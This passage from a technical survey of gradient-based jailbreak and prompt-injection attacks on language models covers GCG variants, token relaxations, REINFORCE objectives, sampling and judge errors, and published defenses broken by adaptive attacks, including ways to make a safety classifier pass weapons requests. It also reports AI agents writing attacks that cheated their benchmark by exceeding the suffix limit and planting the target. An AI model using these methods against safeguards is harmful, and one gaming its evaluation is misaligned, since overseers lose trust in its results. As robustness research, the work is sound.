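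### Searching over mixtures of tokens

A continuous relaxation searches over mixtures of tokens instead of single tokens. Each suffix position has a nonnegative weight for every token in the vocabulary, and these weights add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. Because the weights can change by small amounts, the attack can follow the gradient at all positions at once, much as PGD does with pixels. When the search ends, the attack converts each mixture to a real token, usually the one with the largest weight.

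This last step causes the discretization gap. In the toy case from the description of GCG, the loss was (x − 2)² and the tokens were at 0, 1 and 5. A mixture of 75% of the token at 1 and 25% of the token at 5 lands on 2 and has a loss of zero. So does a mixture of 60% of the token at 0 and 40% of the token at 5. Taking the largest weight turns the first mixture into the token at 1, with a loss of 1, and the second into the token at 0, with a loss of 4. Because both mixtures have the same relaxed loss, minimizing it doesn't favor the one that gives the better token. A search that started from the token at 0 could reach a relaxed loss of zero and still return the token at 0.

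Later methods narrow the gap by pushing the mixtures toward single tokens during the search. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, do this with two projections. After each gradient step, the first projection moves the weights to the nearest valid mixture by subtracting the same amount from all of them and setting negative results to zero. For example, suppose a vocabulary of three tokens has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, gradients of −2, 0 and 1, and a step size of 0.2. The step changes the weights to 0.9, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1.2. The projection then subtracts 0.1 and gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so one token has dropped out. The second projection limits how spread out the mixture is by capping its Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0.32 for this mixture and 0 for a single token.

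Exponentiated gradient descent, which Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) use in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiplies instead of subtracting:

new weight ∝ old weight · exp(−step size × gradient).

Weights can't become negative under this rule, and dividing by their sum makes them a valid mixture, so the method needs no projection. In the same example, the weights become 0.617, 0.248 and 0.135. But no weight reaches zero, so the method needs another way to concentrate each mixture on one token. A later version, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), adds a term that controls the spread of each mixture and a penalty on its distance from its highest-weighted token. Biswas and colleagues compared attacks at equal numbers of steps, which gives GCG far more compute than the relaxations.

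The dense-to-sparse attack ADC, from *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* by Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), ties the number of tokens mixed at each position to the progress of the search. After each step it counts the target tokens that the model still gets wrong, averages this count over recent steps to get w, and keeps only about 2^w tokens at every position. A position can hold up to 1,024 tokens when ten target tokens are wrong, 8 when three are wrong, and 1 when none are. By the time the relaxed suffix works, it should consist of real tokens, with little or no gap remaining. ADC also runs 16 searches in parallel by default and saves the best string of real tokens from any of them.

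In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) let the input vectors move freely instead of using mixtures, but add a penalty of λ‖e − ē‖², which pulls each vector e toward the average ē of all token embeddings. Most real embeddings lie close to that average, so the nearest real token is never very far away. On 200 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded 31.5% of the time by the stricter of two standards, compared with 5% for a similar attack without the penalty, 7% for PGD over mixtures and 10% for GCG.

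### Thirty-three methods at equal compute

The papers above use different judges, requests and budgets, so their numbers do not show which attack searches best. *Claudini* tests 33 methods, published between 2019 and 2026, on one task. Each method has 10^17 FLOPs to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, with no other text in the prompt. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this budget allows about 286,000 forward passes, slightly more than a standard GCG run uses.

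Random targets test only the search. They don't reward jailbreaking tricks, such as giving extra weight to the first word of a compliant answer, and the researchers removed most such components. A method that does badly on random targets may still be good at jailbreaks.

The researchers then tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a Bayesian hyperparameter search program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the average loss on new targets across five models, where lower is better. A dash means that *Claudini* doesn't report this loss for a tuned version.

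| Method | What it changes | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSGM | gradient scaling | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| LSGM with LILA | gradient scaling and intermediate activations | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | momentum | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG (Jia and colleagues) | combined swaps, tested | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | small draft model | 4.10 | – |
| GCG | – | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| PGD over mixtures | relaxation | 4.44 | – |
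| ADC | relaxation | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| MAGIC | simultaneous swaps, untested | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| T-GCG | random choices | 9.95 | – |
| Regularized relaxation | free vectors with a pull | 16.48 | – |

(*Claudini* itself calls LSGM with LILA "I-GCG", and lists the method of Jia and colleagues as "MC-GCG".)

Tuning improved GCG from 4.43 to 3.26, about level with the best published successor at its default settings. Comparing a new attack with untuned GCG can therefore make better settings look like a better algorithm. Some of the successors' ideas do help, since MAC and LSGM with LILA still clearly beat GCG when all three are tuned the same way. I-GCG's extra evaluations also appear to be worth the compute, as MAGIC does worse without them.

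At equal compute, probe sampling's large speedup shrinks to a modest gain. The relaxations take many more steps than GCG but only match it on average. Regularized relaxation does far worse than in its own paper. Random targets may suit it badly, but the reversal shows how much the ranking of attacks can depend on the task.

Losses also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. ADC had a loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, the lowest of any method, and 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Tuning it on Qwen reduced the Qwen loss to 5.24 but raised the loss on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89. More generally, as the Optuna search continued, the loss kept falling on the training targets but stopped improving on new ones.

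### Attacks written by AI agents

*Claudini* also lets AI agents write new attacks. The agent is Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments. It receives the published methods' code and results, along with a script that scores a new method within the fixed budget. In each round it reads the earlier results, writes a new search algorithm, runs it and plans the next attempt. The agent does not write any suffixes itself.

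On random targets, the agent had 100 rounds, and the researchers moved it from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B when progress stalled. By round 6 it had beaten the best result from Optuna's 2,500 trials. Version 82 averaged a loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. On Llama-3-8B, which the agent had never used, version 82 had a loss of 0.77, compared with 2.01 for the same tuned method. But on Llama-2-7B it did worse than GCG, even though the agent had spent 44 rounds on that model. Its loss there was 4.49, compared with 4.15 for plain GCG and 3.05 for tuned GCG.

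These algorithms had been developed on meaningless strings and three unrelated models. The researchers next tried them, without further development, on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. They used a realistic task, in which the attack had to make the model output a fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. With a 20-token suffix and 10^18 FLOPs, the best tuned published method succeeded on 82% of 50 instructions, and the best agent-written algorithms succeeded on 100%.

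However, the attacks fed token IDs directly to the model. When an attacker sends the suffix as text, the tokenizer may split it into different tokens, and some of the attacks might then fail.

A separate experiment attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that flags messages that violate a safety policy. The 30-token suffix had to make the model skip its reasoning and declare a harmful request safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 3 × 10^17 FLOPs for each. The best published method, LSGM with LILA, succeeded on 47.5%. Two independent agent runs produced methods that succeeded on 75% and 80%, although the paper's appendix gives the 75% figure as 40%. The leading published methods had lower losses than the agent's on the training request (0.01 to 0.03,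 compared with 0.30 and 0.13) but higher losses on new requests (0.91 to 1.23, compared with 0.37 and 0.23).

The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in the first Safeguard run, the agent began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for lucky random seeds and starting each run from the previous best suffix. This cut the training loss to 0.028 but did not help on new requests. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 put the 10-token target itself into the starting suffix, since the suffix had room for 15 tokens. The loss on new random targets fell to 0.04, but this version did worse than the tuned published methods on Meta-SecAlign.

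Most of the real progress came from combining published ideas and changing their settings. Version 82 is ADC with a mild form of LSGM and a different way of adding up the losses of its parallel searches. An agent running Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at essentially the same algorithm. In the Safeguard experiment, one run combined MAC's momentum with TAO-Attack's direction-based scoring. The other combined I-GCG's merged swaps with regular random changes to the best suffix, which were meant to help the search escape when it got stuck. Such escape mechanisms were the main new ideas. The agents' success depended on the published methods. An Opus 4.6 agent that started with only GCG and internet access reached a loss of 2.12 on the training targets, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library.

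### Attack compute and model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured the success rates of GCG and two other attacks across a range of compute budgets. They mostly attacked classifiers, such as spam filters, because a wrong label is an unambiguous success. They built these classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Across models, sizes and attacks, the success rate rose smoothly with the compute used for the attack.

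After adversarial training, the attack success rate still rose smoothly with attack compute, but from a lower level. Against Pythia spam filters, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. At every model size, when a defender doubled the training compute, an attacker could keep up by less than doubling the attack compute. Larger models shifted the balance toward the defender, and if that trend continues, attacks on sufficiently large models could eventually need more compute than the defense.

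Model size alone did not reliably protect against GCG. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On spam, it was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted harmful requests better, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. *The Resurgence of GCG* reports a steep fall in GCG's success between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters, but the three models compared come from different families, so size is only one possible cause.

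With the same number of FLOPs, an attack can run roughly a tenth as many steps on a 70-billion-parameter model as on a 7-billion-parameter one, so the larger model may look more robust simply because the search was shorter. To allow for this, *Claudini* gave attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B ten times the compute budget of those on the 8B version.

### What tuning implies for a default attack

In the Safeguard results, one agent-written attack broke 32 of the 40 requests, while the best published method broke 19. At least 32 requests were therefore breakable, and the published method broke at most 59% of the breakable requests. A developer who had tested the model with that method alone, and assumed the other 21 requests were safe, would have been wrong about at least 13 of them.

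Unlike AutoAttack, token attacks don't yet have settings that suit every model, as ADC's results on Qwen and Llama-2 show. The problem is worse with defended models. According to *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a handmade starting suffix to break models further trained to resist attacks. Finding one string took 12 GPU-hours on average. With standard settings, many of those searches would probably have failed, making the defenses look stronger than they were.

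One response is to adjust the attack as it runs. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with a small search, then increase the suffix length and number of steps and widen the choice of target strings when progress stalls, using the same rules for every model. They report a 100% success rate on 40 open models, with suffixes averaging about seven tokens. But the scoring formula they use to judge success also helps choose the target strings during the attack, so the search may partly exploit the judge's mistakes, and the result needs confirmation from a separate judge.

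A default test for language models probably has to standardize the procedure rather than the attack settings, since fixed settings work so unevenly. The procedure would run several attacks, because their ranking changes from model to model. It would tune each attack on the model under test, using requests excluded from the final evaluation, and report the success rate at several compute budgets that include the compute used for tuning. A single untuned attack could still serve as a quick first check.

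*Claudini* argues that a new defense should at least withstand attacks developed by an AI agent. This test would be much stronger but less repeatable, because the result depends on which agent develops the attacks. With the same library of methods and the same budget, Kimi K2.6 reached a loss of 0.24 on new random targets, while GLM-5.1 reached only 3.64, worse than Optuna's 2.45.

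## What the attacks optimize and how success is scored

A better search helps a tester only if moving the loss in the direction the attack optimizes also brings the attack closer to its goal. For image classifiers, it nearly always does. The attack raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class, and it succeeds once another class is more probable. With ten classes, a loss above log 10, or about 2.30, guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. A loss below log 2, or about 0.69, guarantees a correct label.

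GCG and most of its successors minimize the target-string loss, while the tester wants to know whether the model will give a harmful answer. The two quantities are

target-string loss = −log p(s | x)

expected harm = Σ p(y | x) · h(y)

Here x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and s is the target string. The sum runs over every answer y the model could give, and h(y) is a judge's score, from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for a fully harmful one.

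A suffix with a lower loss can also have a lower expected harm. In an invented example, suffix A gives the target a probability of 0.9, but nine out of ten answers that begin with the target turn into refusals. Suffix B gives the target a probability of only 0.02, but 40% of the model's answers are harmful and begin with other words. GCG would keep A because its loss is 0.11 and B's is 3.91, even though A's expected harm is about 0.09 and B's is at least 0.40.

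### Low loss without a harmful answer

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a GCG suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B. The model began its answer as the attacker wanted but finished it harmlessly.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how common such cases are. They ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and read every answer themselves, counting it as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. By this standard GCG failed about 90% of the time on each model, but the types of failure differed. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused and instead stopped after the opening sentence or gave an answer that missed the point, sometimes sarcastically. Attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer refusals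 but more of the other two failures, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

The group then skipped the search and wrote the target directly into the beginning of the model's answer, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and let the model continue. Outright refusals disappeared, but most answers were still incomplete or unfaithful to the request. Even a perfect optimizer might therefore fail, although a suffix that reached zero loss could also influence the rest of the answer, which a forced opening does not.

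The standard target can also be needlessly hard to reach. Llama-3 rarely starts an answer with the target's first word, and when Zhu and colleagues dropped that word, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that mishandling a single whitespace token before the target could reduce GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 28%. The mistake causes no error message, and the token usually disappears when software converts the output back to text.

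### Choosing a target for each model

Zhu and colleagues keep the target-string loss but choose the string to suit the attacked model. Models without refusal training first write many possible openings for a harmful answer. The method then scores each opening on two measures, and the best candidates do well on both. The first is how often a harmful answer follows when the attacked model is forced to start with the opening. The second is how likely the attacked model is to produce the opening without an attack, which matters because a likely opening needs less optimization.

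The attack can also aim for several openings at once, by minimizing

−log Σ p(s | x),

where the sum runs over the chosen openings. If one opening has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, this loss is 0.67. Adding up the two separate losses would give 5.30 and push the search to make both openings likely, when the attacker needs only one.

On Llama-3, the new targets raised GCG's success rate from 16% to 70%. Letting GCG optimize the whole prompt, not just a suffix, raised it further to 80%. Longer suffixes also helped with the new targets but not with the old one. A tester who saw no benefit from longer suffixes with the old target might have wrongly concluded that GCG had already found every attack it could.

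### Optimizing the judge's score

A chosen target is still a guess about how a harmful answer will begin. Geisler and colleagues instead optimize the expected harm, using REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. Nobody can add up all possible answers, but sampling can estimate the gradient of the sum. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

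∇ expected harm = Σ p(y | x) · h(y) · ∇log p(y | x).

The right-hand side is an average over the model's answers, so the attack can estimate it by sampling a few answers, having a judge score them, and averaging the results. Each term ∇log p(y | x) is the gradient that GCG already computes, with a sampled answer in place of the target string.

To reduce the noise in an estimate from a few answers, the method weights each answer by its score minus the average score of the others. Three answers with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 get weights of 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the search makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. If all the answers are harmless, these weights are zero and give the search no direction. The method therefore subtracts a small constant, which makes the search move away from all of them.

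At the start of an attack on a well-trained model, almost every sampled answer is a refusal, so the method doesn't rely on random samples alone. It uses up to four answers: the usual target string extended to a longer answer, one random sample, the model's most likely answer, and the best harmful answer found so far. This biases the estimate but makes it useful much sooner. On Llama 3 8B, adding only a random sample to the usual target left the success rate at about 35%. Including the harmful answer raised it to 56%, and including the most likely answer, to 73%.

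The table gives success rates in percent on 200 HarmBench requests, for GCG and for the PGD attack over mixtures of tokens. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | GCG, target string | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, target string | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
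| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The group also attacked Llama 3 8B defended with circuit breakers, a training method that makes the model's output break down when it starts to produce harmful content. Standard GCG succeeded on 2% of requests, so a developer who ran only that attack would have thought the defense almost unbreakable. REINFORCE succeeded on 23%. When the search started from harmful answers that the undefended model had given, the rate was 50%, counting only requests where the attack on the undefended model had worked. Standard GCG with the targets of Zhu and colleagues reached 14%.

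Most of the improvement seems to come from using the new objective to choose among candidate swaps. With that change, GCG clearly beat its standard version, whether it proposed swaps at random or with the original gradient. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, so the objective used for the final choice matters more.

A REINFORCE step took 9.4 times as long as a standard GCG step on average, because REINFORCE has to generate answers and evaluate every candidate on longer texts. Comparing the two at 500 steps therefore favors REINFORCE. But on Llama 3 8B, REINFORCE also beat standard GCG for most running times when standard GCG could run for 5,000 steps.

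### One answer or many

The same prompt can lead to different answers. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks its most likely next token, so it gives one fixed answer. Under sampling, it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely ones. Most chat services use some form of sampling, but many papers score a single greedy answer.

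Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer in 5% of samples. The greedy answer is probably a refusal, so the attack scores zero on this request. In n independent samples, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n.

This is 40% for 10 samples and 92% for 50. The prompt is the same in each case.

The success rate with one sample per request doesn't determine the rate with more. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 requests, and attacks on both succeed 5% of the time with one sample. If each request to the first model has a 5% chance of success per sample, about 92 will succeed at least once in 50 samples. If five requests to the second model always succeed and the other 95 never do, the number stays at five.

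*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on 100 HarmBench requests. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent after 250 steps with the usual target.

| Model | 1 answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from a compliant opening | 4 | 52 |

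Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 when testers sample one answer per request, but less robust when they sample 50. The last model shows the largest relative change. A tester who sampled one answer would report near-total robustness, even though an attacker who kept regenerating answers could succeed on half the requests.

The extra answers take little compute. One GCG step takes about as much compute as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens each, so 50 answers take roughly half as much as a step. Moving compute from optimization to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total compute. In some cases it matched the usual success rate with a hundredth of the compute.

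Repeated sampling can also produce harmful answers without any attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, requests with no suffix produced at least one harmful answer in 50 samples 46% of the time, while GCG succeeded 37% of the time with one sample. A fair test of a suffix has to compare it with the unmodified request at the same number of samples.

Beyer and colleagues also found that GCG mainly makes refusals rarer. Among answers that were not refusals, the share of seriously harmful ones hardly changed during the search. REINFORCE showed the same pattern even though it optimizes a harm score, and they could not explain why. GCG therefore seems to measure how firmly a model refuses more than how much harm it could do once it complies.

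The best objective may also depend on the number of samples. The group tried a loss that has no target string and instead makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, so that its answers vary more. On Llama 3.1 8B, this loss did worse than the usual target-string loss with one sampled answer (29% against 37%) but better with 50 (84% against 79%).

A tester can also spread the tries over different prompts. GCG normally keeps only the suffix from its last step. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested 250 GCG suffixes per request, took one greedy answer for each, and counted the request as broken if any of them worked. This can only raise the success rate. The extra tries may matter more than the variety of prompts, since drawing all answers from the final suffix did about as well in the sampling experiments as spreading them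 over the run.

Small differences in setup still change the result with this kind of scoring. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* reports success rates for GCG on Llama-3.1-8B between 71% and 85%, depending on the chat template, the filter for forbidden tokens and the numerical precision. The rate was 47% without a system message (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a chat). Testing a limited number of requests also adds uncertainty. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

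### What judges get wrong

Every additional answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time. A model that never gives a harmful answer would still appear broken on about 40% of requests after 50 samples each, and on 99% after 512. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* concludes that at large sample sizes, the attack success rate measures the judge's errors rather than the attack's strength. Real errors cluster on certain requests, so the rate would rise more slowly than in this example, but it would still rise.

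The 213% figure for judges' overestimates comes from one combination of attack and model in that paper. The attack, Inpainting, used a diffusion language model to write prompts for Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. The success rate was 36.7% according to StrongREJECT, a widely used judge. One of the researchers, who did not know which attack or defense had produced each answer, read all 65 answers that the judge had flagged. By those labels, the rate was 11.7%. This is a poor estimate of the typical error because only one person labeled the answers and the defense is known for garbled output, but it shows how large the error can be.

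That test counted an answer as harmful only if the judge's score passed 0.8, a stricter threshold than the 0.5 used in many papers. With 512 answers per request, GCG's success rate on the undefended Llama 3 8B was 87% at the 0.5 threshold and 53% at 0.8. On a version with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist disturbances of its internal activations, the rates were 48% and 10%.

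Zhu and colleagues saw a similar overestimate on Gemma-2, where some judges gave a success rate of nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%. The judges handled outright refusals well but made their mistakes on incomplete and unfaithful answers, which the newer models gave more often. The group added that none of the answers, even the successful ones, contained dangerous information that was not already on the internet.

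The largest human audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), with 6,642 labeled answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't help. On Llama-3.1-8B, another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one with a probability between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing.

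To save labor, the researchers had people label only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. The audit therefore leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right, and judges would appear much more accurate on a random sample of answers. Success rates, however, depend on the flagged answers. The audit's counts and percentages for harmful and harmless answers contradict each other, so the overall share of false alarms is uncertain. Its labelers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even with instructions that would not work, which is a more lenient standard than that of Zhu and colleagues.

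Using several judges helps only partly, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. A better option is to have people label a sample of the flagged answers, then correct the success rate using the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison in the audit, this correction moved Best-of-N, an attack that retries a request many times with random changes, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

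Collecting several flagged answers per request also helps. If the judge's precision is 30%, one flagged answer means a 30% chance that the attack worked. Five flagged answers would raise that to 83% if the judge's errors were independent, but a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request may well misclassify the next.

A further concern with REINFORCE is that Geisler and colleagues used the same HarmBench judge to guide GCG and to score the result. The search could have favored answers that this judge wrongly marks as harmful. They saw no systematic sign of this in randomly chosen examples, but JailJudge's lowest value in the audit, 0.48, was for answers from this attack. The size of the gains in the table will remain uncertain until people or an unrelated judge check them.

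Judges also miss harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers that judges missed by up to 24 percentage points. Attacks aimed at the judge made some judges label every harmful answer as safe.

### What "failed" and "succeeded" can mean

When a paper reports that GCG failed on a request, the model may have resisted it, but there are other explanations:

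- The search never made the target likely. The final loss reveals this.
- The target became likely, but no harmful answer followed. Forcing the opening directly shows whether this target could have worked at all.
- The prompt works one time in twenty, and the tester looked at one greedy answer. Fifty samples would probably expose this.
- The model gave a harmful answer that the judge missed, which only a human reader or a better judge would notice.

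Evaluators also need to check a reported success by reading the answer and measuring how often the model gives such answers to the same request without the attack. A figure such as "GCG reached 80%" means little without the number of answers per request, the decoding method, the judge and the judge's threshold.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before their answer, which makes the choice of target harder. The opening of the answer may now come hundreds or thousands of tokens after the prompt. Its probability is

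p(s | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(s | x, r),

where the sum runs over every reasoning text r that the model might write. GCG can't compute this sum. It could keep one sampled reasoning text fixed and optimize the suffix for that text, but a new suffix would lead the model to reason differently.

The attacker could instead target the opening of the reasoning, but the model would still have plenty of opportunity to change course and refuse. The attacker could also make the model skip its reasoning, as the attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard in *Claudini* did. This tests a real weakness, but a failed attack would reveal little about how the model behaves when it does reason. GCG's 4.0% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, another reasoning model, could likewise reflect a poor target as much as a robust model.

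Optimizing the expected harm avoids having to choose a target, since a judge can score the final answer and ignore the reasoning. The REINFORCE formula still holds if y includes both the reasoning and the answer, but the search takes much more computation. Geisler and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens during the search, which many models would use up before finishing their reasoning. Even at that length, evaluating one step's candidates took 8.9 seconds on Llama 3, compared with 1.2 seconds for the standard target.

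There is some evidence that scoring only the final answer works on reasoning models, but it comes from an attack that doesn't use gradients. *All you need to break LLMs* reports that the IHO attack, which trains another model to write prompts that a judge scores highly, succeeded on 85% of requests to GLM-5.3-Flash within 128 tries, with the model's reasoning at its low setting.

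## How often token attacks miss weaknesses that other attacks find

When GCG fails on a request, either no working prompt exists or the search missed one. Researchers need requests they know are breakable to measure how often GCG misses. They can find a solution by brute force, plant one during training, or run a different attack and see where it succeeds.

### Cases with a known solution

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked the chat model Vicuna with ARCA and GBDA, two leading token attacks of the time. Given 30 tokens, ARCA made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in 8% of cases at best, and GBDA in 1%. These low rates could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak, so the group built a test in which every case had a solution.

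The test used GPT-2, a small, older model. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded how GPT-2 continued the text. After the word "Barack", for example, the model almost always writes "Obama", but a few unusual sequences make it write a closing bracket instead. They used the rarest continuation as the target, and an attack passed if it found any sequence that produced it. The table gives pass rates in percent.

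| Tokens available to the attack | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as brute force used | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

The cases were hard, since only about one context in a million produced the target. Still, 256,000 random guesses, the number of evaluations in a standard GCG run, would solve about 23% of them. ARCA solved about half as many, using the same number of tokens as brute force. The two budgets may differ, but a search that uses gradients should not do worse than random guessing on this scale.

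GCG appeared a month later, so the test did not include it. On a similar task, GCG made Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings in 88% of cases. The phrases and the prompt format differed, but a jump from 8% to 88% suggests that Vicuna had looked robust mainly because the earlier attacks were weak. Carlini and colleagues had also used PGD on the images shown to four models that accept both pictures and text. It succeeded every time, which led them to conjecture that a better text attack would succeed too. The equal-compute results in *Claudini* show that token attacks have improved further since GCG.

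A 2024 competition posed a similar problem on chat models. The organizers trained five versions of Llama-2-7B to stop refusing requests followed by a secret string of 5 to 15 tokens. Entrants had to find that string or another that worked about as well, and a separate model scored the safety of the resulting answers. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) won with a gradient-free random search, which they describe in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*.

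On four of the five models, the top entry's strings lowered the safety score 91% to 98% as much as the planted strings did. On the fifth, the figure was only 62%, and neither of the next two entries did better, so all three missed the much stronger planted string.

The winners also had an advantage that a tester would normally lack. Because the five models came from the same original, the winners could compare the models' token embeddings and pick out the tokens whose embeddings had changed most in training. This cut the candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth, where the search did worst.

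### Random search and better starting points

Andriushchenko and colleagues used much the same search to find jailbreaks. They put the request into a hand-written template of instructions and added 25 tokens at the end. At each step, the search randomly changed a few neighboring tokens and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin with the first word of a compliant answer. That probability was the only information the search needed from inside the model.

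The template alone never worked on 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, about the same as the 54% that another group had measured for GCG on these requests. A run of random search takes at most 10,000 evaluations, which is 4% of GCG's 256,000, but each request could get up to ten runs.

One sanity check from work on images is that an attack with gradients should beat one without them. If the two perform equally well, the gradient-based search is probably missing weaknesses. The comparison is less clear here because GCG ran without the template and might have done better with it.

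A second experiment is easier to interpret. The group first ran random search on an easy request, then used the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder ones. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 50% to 100%. The template, the number of tokens and the objective stayed the same, so a working suffix must have existed for every request, and the search from the usual starting point had failed to find one for 25 of the 50.

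Checkpoint-GCG, an attack from 2025, applies this idea to models that developers have fine-tuned to resist attacks. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, and developers usually save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The attack finds a suffix for an early checkpoint, which is still easy to break, and uses it to start a GCG search on a later one. It repeats this until it reaches the finished model, where it succeeds more often than GCG does with its usual starting suffix.

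The last stage is an ordinary GCG search on the same model that standard GCG attacks, so each additional success is a suffix that standard GCG could have found but did not. In those cases, the fine-tuning made working suffixes harder to find but did not remove them. Few outside attackers have the checkpoints, but a developer testing its own model has them and can use them in the search, which makes a failure to find a working suffix stronger evidence that none exists.

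### Twelve defenses and the attacks that broke them

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against attacks tailored to each one, choosing the methods they expected to work best. One main method uses reinforcement learning. A language model writes a prompt, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. Training then makes the model more likely to use approaches that scored well. The other main method is an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier prompts and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10.

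| Defense | What it does | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the untrusted text | search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | search | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimized protective prompt | GCG | 96% |
| | | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | retrains the model | reinforcement learning | 100% |
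| StruQ | retrains the model | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | retrains the model | search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | add a separate detector | search | above 90% |
| PIGuard | adds a separate detector | search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | reinforcement learning | above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
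| MELON | reruns the system with a harmless task and compares its actions | search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

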